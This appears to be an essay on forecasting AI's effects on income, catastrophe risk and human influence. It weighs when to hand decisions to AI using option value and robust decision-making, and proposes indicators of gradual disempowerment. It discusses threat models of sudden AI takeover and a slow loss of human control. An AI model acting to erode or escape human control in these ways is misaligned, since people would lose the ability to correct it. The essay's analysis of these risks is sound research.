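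Economists' forecasts about income and work bear more directly on purchasing power. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, along with AI specialists, superforecasters and the public. If progress was rapid, the median economist expected the richest tenth of Americans to hold 80% of wealth by 2050, the highest share since 1939. The economists also expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work, down from about 62%. That is far from full automation, even though machines in this scenario outperform people at most tasks.

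The economists' 80% range for yearly growth in 2050 in this scenario ran from 1% to 7%, according to the institute's summary of the survey. They disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a finding that disagreement about AI's capabilities accounted for only 5.2% of the variance in forecasts. Better tests of AI models would therefore settle less of this dispute than evidence about who gets the income when firms use them.

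### Why similar questions get different answers

A different panel gave much higher probabilities of disaster. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the following five years. The experts saw each other's reasons between rounds and could revise their answers. On average, they gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities alone if nobody took further precautions. They put the chance of catastrophic harm from the concentration of power above 10% even if governments and companies took practical precautions.

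Catastrophic harm here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable intangible harm such as irreversible authoritarian rule. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, which is a mostly lower threshold. Its median expert gave such an event a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happened at all, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying these gives about 15% by 2031, lower than the other panel's figure for a single risk.

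Part of the gap comes from the method. Saeri and colleagues averaged their experts' answers, and a few very worried people can raise an average much more than a median. The experts could also count slow or intangible harms. Even with precautions, they put each of the 24 risks above 5%. If the risks were independent, 5% for each would make the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years about 71%. The risks overlap heavily, so the experts' answers don't imply a figure that high, but it is hard to say what figure they do imply. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as summaries of belief and warn against reading them as real-world frequencies.

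Forecasts also depend on how questions are worded. In a survey of AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, the proportion who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction varied from 38% to 51% depending on the wording. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out a more basic mistake. The institute asked its panel what share of panellists would choose each scenario as the best match for 2030, then reported the answers as probabilities. It published a 23% chance of rapid progress, but an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of colleagues to choose the rapid scenario. The institute corrected the report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

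### How good the forecasters are

The institute also checked older predictions on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. It found that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well, and that both underestimated AI progress. Forecasters have kept underestimating it. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one within months. The economists' average estimate of a 14% chance of rapid progress by 2030 is therefore probably too low, and their forecasts for that scenario deserve more attention than their forecasts for the future they thought most likely.

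Forecasters who foresaw AI's technical progress have been much worse at predicting politics and culture. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a 2021 essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo predicted what the world would look like in 2026. He correctly expected chatbots to develop into agents and assistants. He also expected a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate ideological systems, but neither happened as he described. Whether people keep their influence depends on voters, courts and governments, so a forecaster's success at predicting AI's abilities is weak evidence that they can predict this.

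Conditional forecasts also don't show how much of the outcome the condition itself causes. Suppose rapid progress is most likely where governments barely regulate AI. Experts would then expect more disasters in the rapid scenario partly because of the weak regulation, and slowing AI without fixing the regulation would help less than the table suggests. Alexander describes how the institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv* to test whether AI forecasters can separate such causes. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

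Duvenaud and his collaborators are working on a test in which a language model trained only on text written before 1930 tries to predict newspaper headlines from 1940. They could then try the methods that worked for the 1930s on the 2030s. This is a good way to expose overconfidence, but the training data won't include any decade in which machines could do everyone's job.

### When waiting is worth it

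People have to make decisions before better forecasts arrive. Two 1974 papers, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* by Claude Henry, showed why they should be especially careful with choices they can't undo. A government that floods a valley for a reservoir can't get the valley back, but if it waits a year, it may learn what the valley is worth and can still flood it. The benefit of keeping such a choice open is called option value.

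Suppose a society can hand over important decisions to AI systems. If it does, it has an 80% chance of gaining 10 units and a 20% chance of permanently losing 30. If it waits, it loses 1 unit.

| | Goes well (80%) | Goes badly (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over now | +10 | −30 | 2 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | +9 | −1 | 7 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then hand over | +9 | −31 | 1 |

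A society that learned the truth would hand over only in the good case, so waiting would be worth 7. If it learned nothing, it would face the same gamble later and have paid 1 for the delay. With a probability L of learning the truth, waiting is worth

7L + 1(1 − L) = 1 + 6L

which is more than 2 if L is greater than one in six. Waiting is therefore a good bet even if people probably won't learn the answer, as long as it is cheap and they use the time to look.

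Davidson thinks people can deal with gradual disempowerment as it appears. A slow process would give them time to understand it, capable AI could help them respond, and if everyone were losing power, everyone would want to stop it. He suggests leaving most work on the problem until it appears and focusing for now on sudden takeovers, which could leave no time to react.

In terms of the example, Davidson expects people to learn a lot and to be able to reverse their mistakes. If a bad handover caused a loss of 5 units before people reversed it, instead of a permanent loss of 30, handing over immediately would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7, as much as waiting and learning the truth. But he proposes postponing research while firms and governments go on handing over decisions. That isn't waiting in Arrow and Fisher's sense, because it gives up the option not to hand over, so his advice is sound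 only if people can take the decisions back.

Duvenaud doubts that the warning will come in time. He expects the early years to look very good for the average person, with cheap goods and excellent services, and trouble to begin once people and machines compete for something scarce, such as land or energy. Suppose early prosperity is 95% likely if the handover is safe and 90% likely if it is dangerous. Someone who put the chance of danger at 20% should lower it only to about 19% after seeing that prosperity. Decades of comfort could pass without anyone learning much about whether the handover was safe, while people lost the jobs and skills they would need to take back control.

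Davidson's case is strongest for harms that people notice while they still have power. For example, the residents who voted against data centres in November 2026 could object to their electricity bills without a theory of disempowerment. His point about incentives is weaker, because people who have lost their influence may badly want a remedy but be unable to get one.

Waiting also does harm, some of it permanent. The panel's medians imply that rapid AI progress would prevent about 1.1 million deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria by 2050, compared with slow progress. If the harm from delay exceeded 6 units in the example, handing over at once would be better even for a society that was sure to learn the truth by waiting. If a country waits alone, its rivals may also make the choice for it. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* still lists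 the conditions for stopping or continuing AI development as an open research question.

### Choosing without reliable probabilities

The calculations above use a probability of disaster, and estimates range from a few per cent to 80%, but some decision rules work without one.

A precautionary rule requires people to prevent serious and irreversible harm before they have proof that it will happen. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective environmental protection. A strict version compares options only by their worst outcomes. In the example, it would forbid the handover even if the chance of disaster were one in a million, because −30 is worse than anything that could follow from keeping control.

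The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strict version of the principle forbids every option, because doing nothing could also end terribly. Without advanced AI, for example, people might fail to cure a disease or stop a pandemic. This objection refutes the strict version but not the mild one, which supports cheap safeguards such as keeping staff who could run a power grid without AI.

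Robust decision-making means looking for a policy that does reasonably well in many possible futures. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, an American research organisation, set out the approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts test a policy in thousands of computer-simulated futures, find the ones where it fails, and change the policy to cope with them. On a smaller scale, analysts can compare a full handover to AI with a limited trial that people can end.

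| | AI proves safe | AI proves dangerous | Best if the chance of danger is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over everything | +10 | −30 | below 12.5% |
| Limited trial | +6 | −2 | 12.5% to 75% |
| Hand over nothing | 0 | 0 | above 75% |

Someone who thinks the chance of danger is 15% and someone who thinks it is 70% should both choose the trial, so they can agree on what to do without agreeing on how likely the danger is.

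The result depends on which policies and futures the analysts include. If competition would turn every limited trial into a full handover, the middle row should read +6 and −30, and the trial would be worse than handing over everything at the start unless disaster were certain. Analysts therefore can't avoid the dispute about whether people could reverse course, but robust decision-making does show how much the result depends on it.

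Helping someone across a road delays the traffic slightly, which could change who meets whom and which children are born a century from now. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves argues that people can ignore such effects, because they have no reason to expect them to be good rather than bad. She finds it more troubling when there are substantial reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, slowing AI in one country might give its institutions time to adapt, or let a dictatorship take the lead. Suppose the long-run effect is either +100 or −100, and we can only narrow the chance of a good effect to between 40% and 60%. The expected value is then somewhere between −20 and +20, and the 1 unit lost by waiting hardly matters.

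One objection is that people can't avoid choosing. Letting firms automate as they like also has vast effects that are hard to foresee, so anyone who refuses to compare the options in practice accepts whatever is already happening. People forced to bet will name some odds, which they can improve as evidence arrives. Greaves's problem remains, because those odds may be so arbitrary that one new argument could reverse the decision. Although the problem is a good reason to distrust confident claims about the next thousand years, it gives people little reason to ignore a government that has just cut its citizens' income.

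### What to track

Good indicators would raise the chance of learning the truth before it is too late. The Forecasting Research Institute has experimented with choosing questions by their value of information, which is how much better a decision becomes once people know the answer. In the handover example, early prosperity is a poor indicator because watching for it raises the expected value of the decision only from 2 to 2.2. A better indicator would be a warning sign with a 20% chance of appearing. If it appeared, the chance of danger would rise to 60%, and if it didn't, the chance would fall to 10%. A society that handed over only when the sign was absent would expect 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, so this indicator would be worth 4.8 − 2 = 2.8.

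No known indicator is that good, but several would be informative together.

| Indicator | Worrying change | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share of income | A long fall | Accounting rules and market power also move it, and it may hold up until shortly before a collapse |
| Spending by the richest tenth | A rising share | It misses owners who direct the economy by reinvesting |
| Taxes on work as a share of public revenue | A long fall | Voters may still control a state that taxes AI companies |
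| Match between public opinion and policy | A weaker link | AI could keep the match close by changing opinion |
| Human share of decision-makers | A long fall | People may stay in place and approve whatever AI proposes |
| Time needed to restore human control | A long rise | Organisations may rehearse only easy cases |

Employment figures are the easiest to collect. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has opened a tournament with 93 questions on subjects such as the number of software developers and unemployment among new graduates. But the figures are harder to interpret, and anyone relying on them alone might blame AI for a change with another cause. Karger and colleagues cite a study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Researchers in Denmark found a similar fall among young workers, but it wasn't strongly linked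 to whether their employers had adopted AI.

Measures of how much people use AI are even less direct. The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators of AI's growing role in the economy, culture and government, but a high score does not necessarily mean that people have lost control.

The last two rows of the table come from Moon and Boudreaux (2026), *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They recommend tracking how many members of "decisive coalitions", the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision, are human. They also recommend that organisations test whether decisions could be returned to people, which would require keeping the necessary skills and knowledge. A hospital might switch off its scheduling system for a day to see whether staff can still run the wards. Such tests bear directly on option value because they measure whether returning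 decisions to people is still possible.

Tests of human oversight can miss failures that come from people's incentives. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes testing oversight by deliberately trying to make it fail. A commenter replied that this would mainly catch failures that testers expect and can easily stage. A supervisor may spot an AI system's error in a drill but keep quiet about a real one for fear of liability.

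Duvenaud said in 2025 that his co-author Deger Turan, the head of Metaculus, was working with others on a "Gradual Disempowerment Index". In July 2026, Metaculus listed three indexes, each combining forecasts on related questions into one score. They covered the spread of AI, readiness for very advanced AI, and threats to American democracy, but not disempowerment. The 40-question democracy index is probably the closest model for a disempowerment index. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* points out that older democracy ratings rely on expert opinion, which sceptics may not trust, whereas forecasters answer questions that events will settle.

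A single score can hide the most important change. Suppose people's purchasing power falls from 50 to 20 on a hundred-point scale, while AI advisers help them follow politics and raise their political influence from 50 to 80. The average stays at 50, but people now depend on the state for income they used to earn. Publishing the component scores separately would show the fall in purchasing power. But whoever designs the index would still choose its questions based on a theory of how people lose influence, so the index could miss a loss that happened in some other way.

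A deeper difficulty, according to Duvenaud, is that an index has to define what a group wants and what would have happened if it had wanted something else. Nobody can check a forecast about an event that never took place. Forecasters could instead take a narrower question, such as how many of the binding local data-centre restrictions that voters passed in November 2026 will still be enforced in 2030. A high number would show that those governments still obeyed their voters on data centres, but it would leave out the measures that residents never proposed because they expected to lose.
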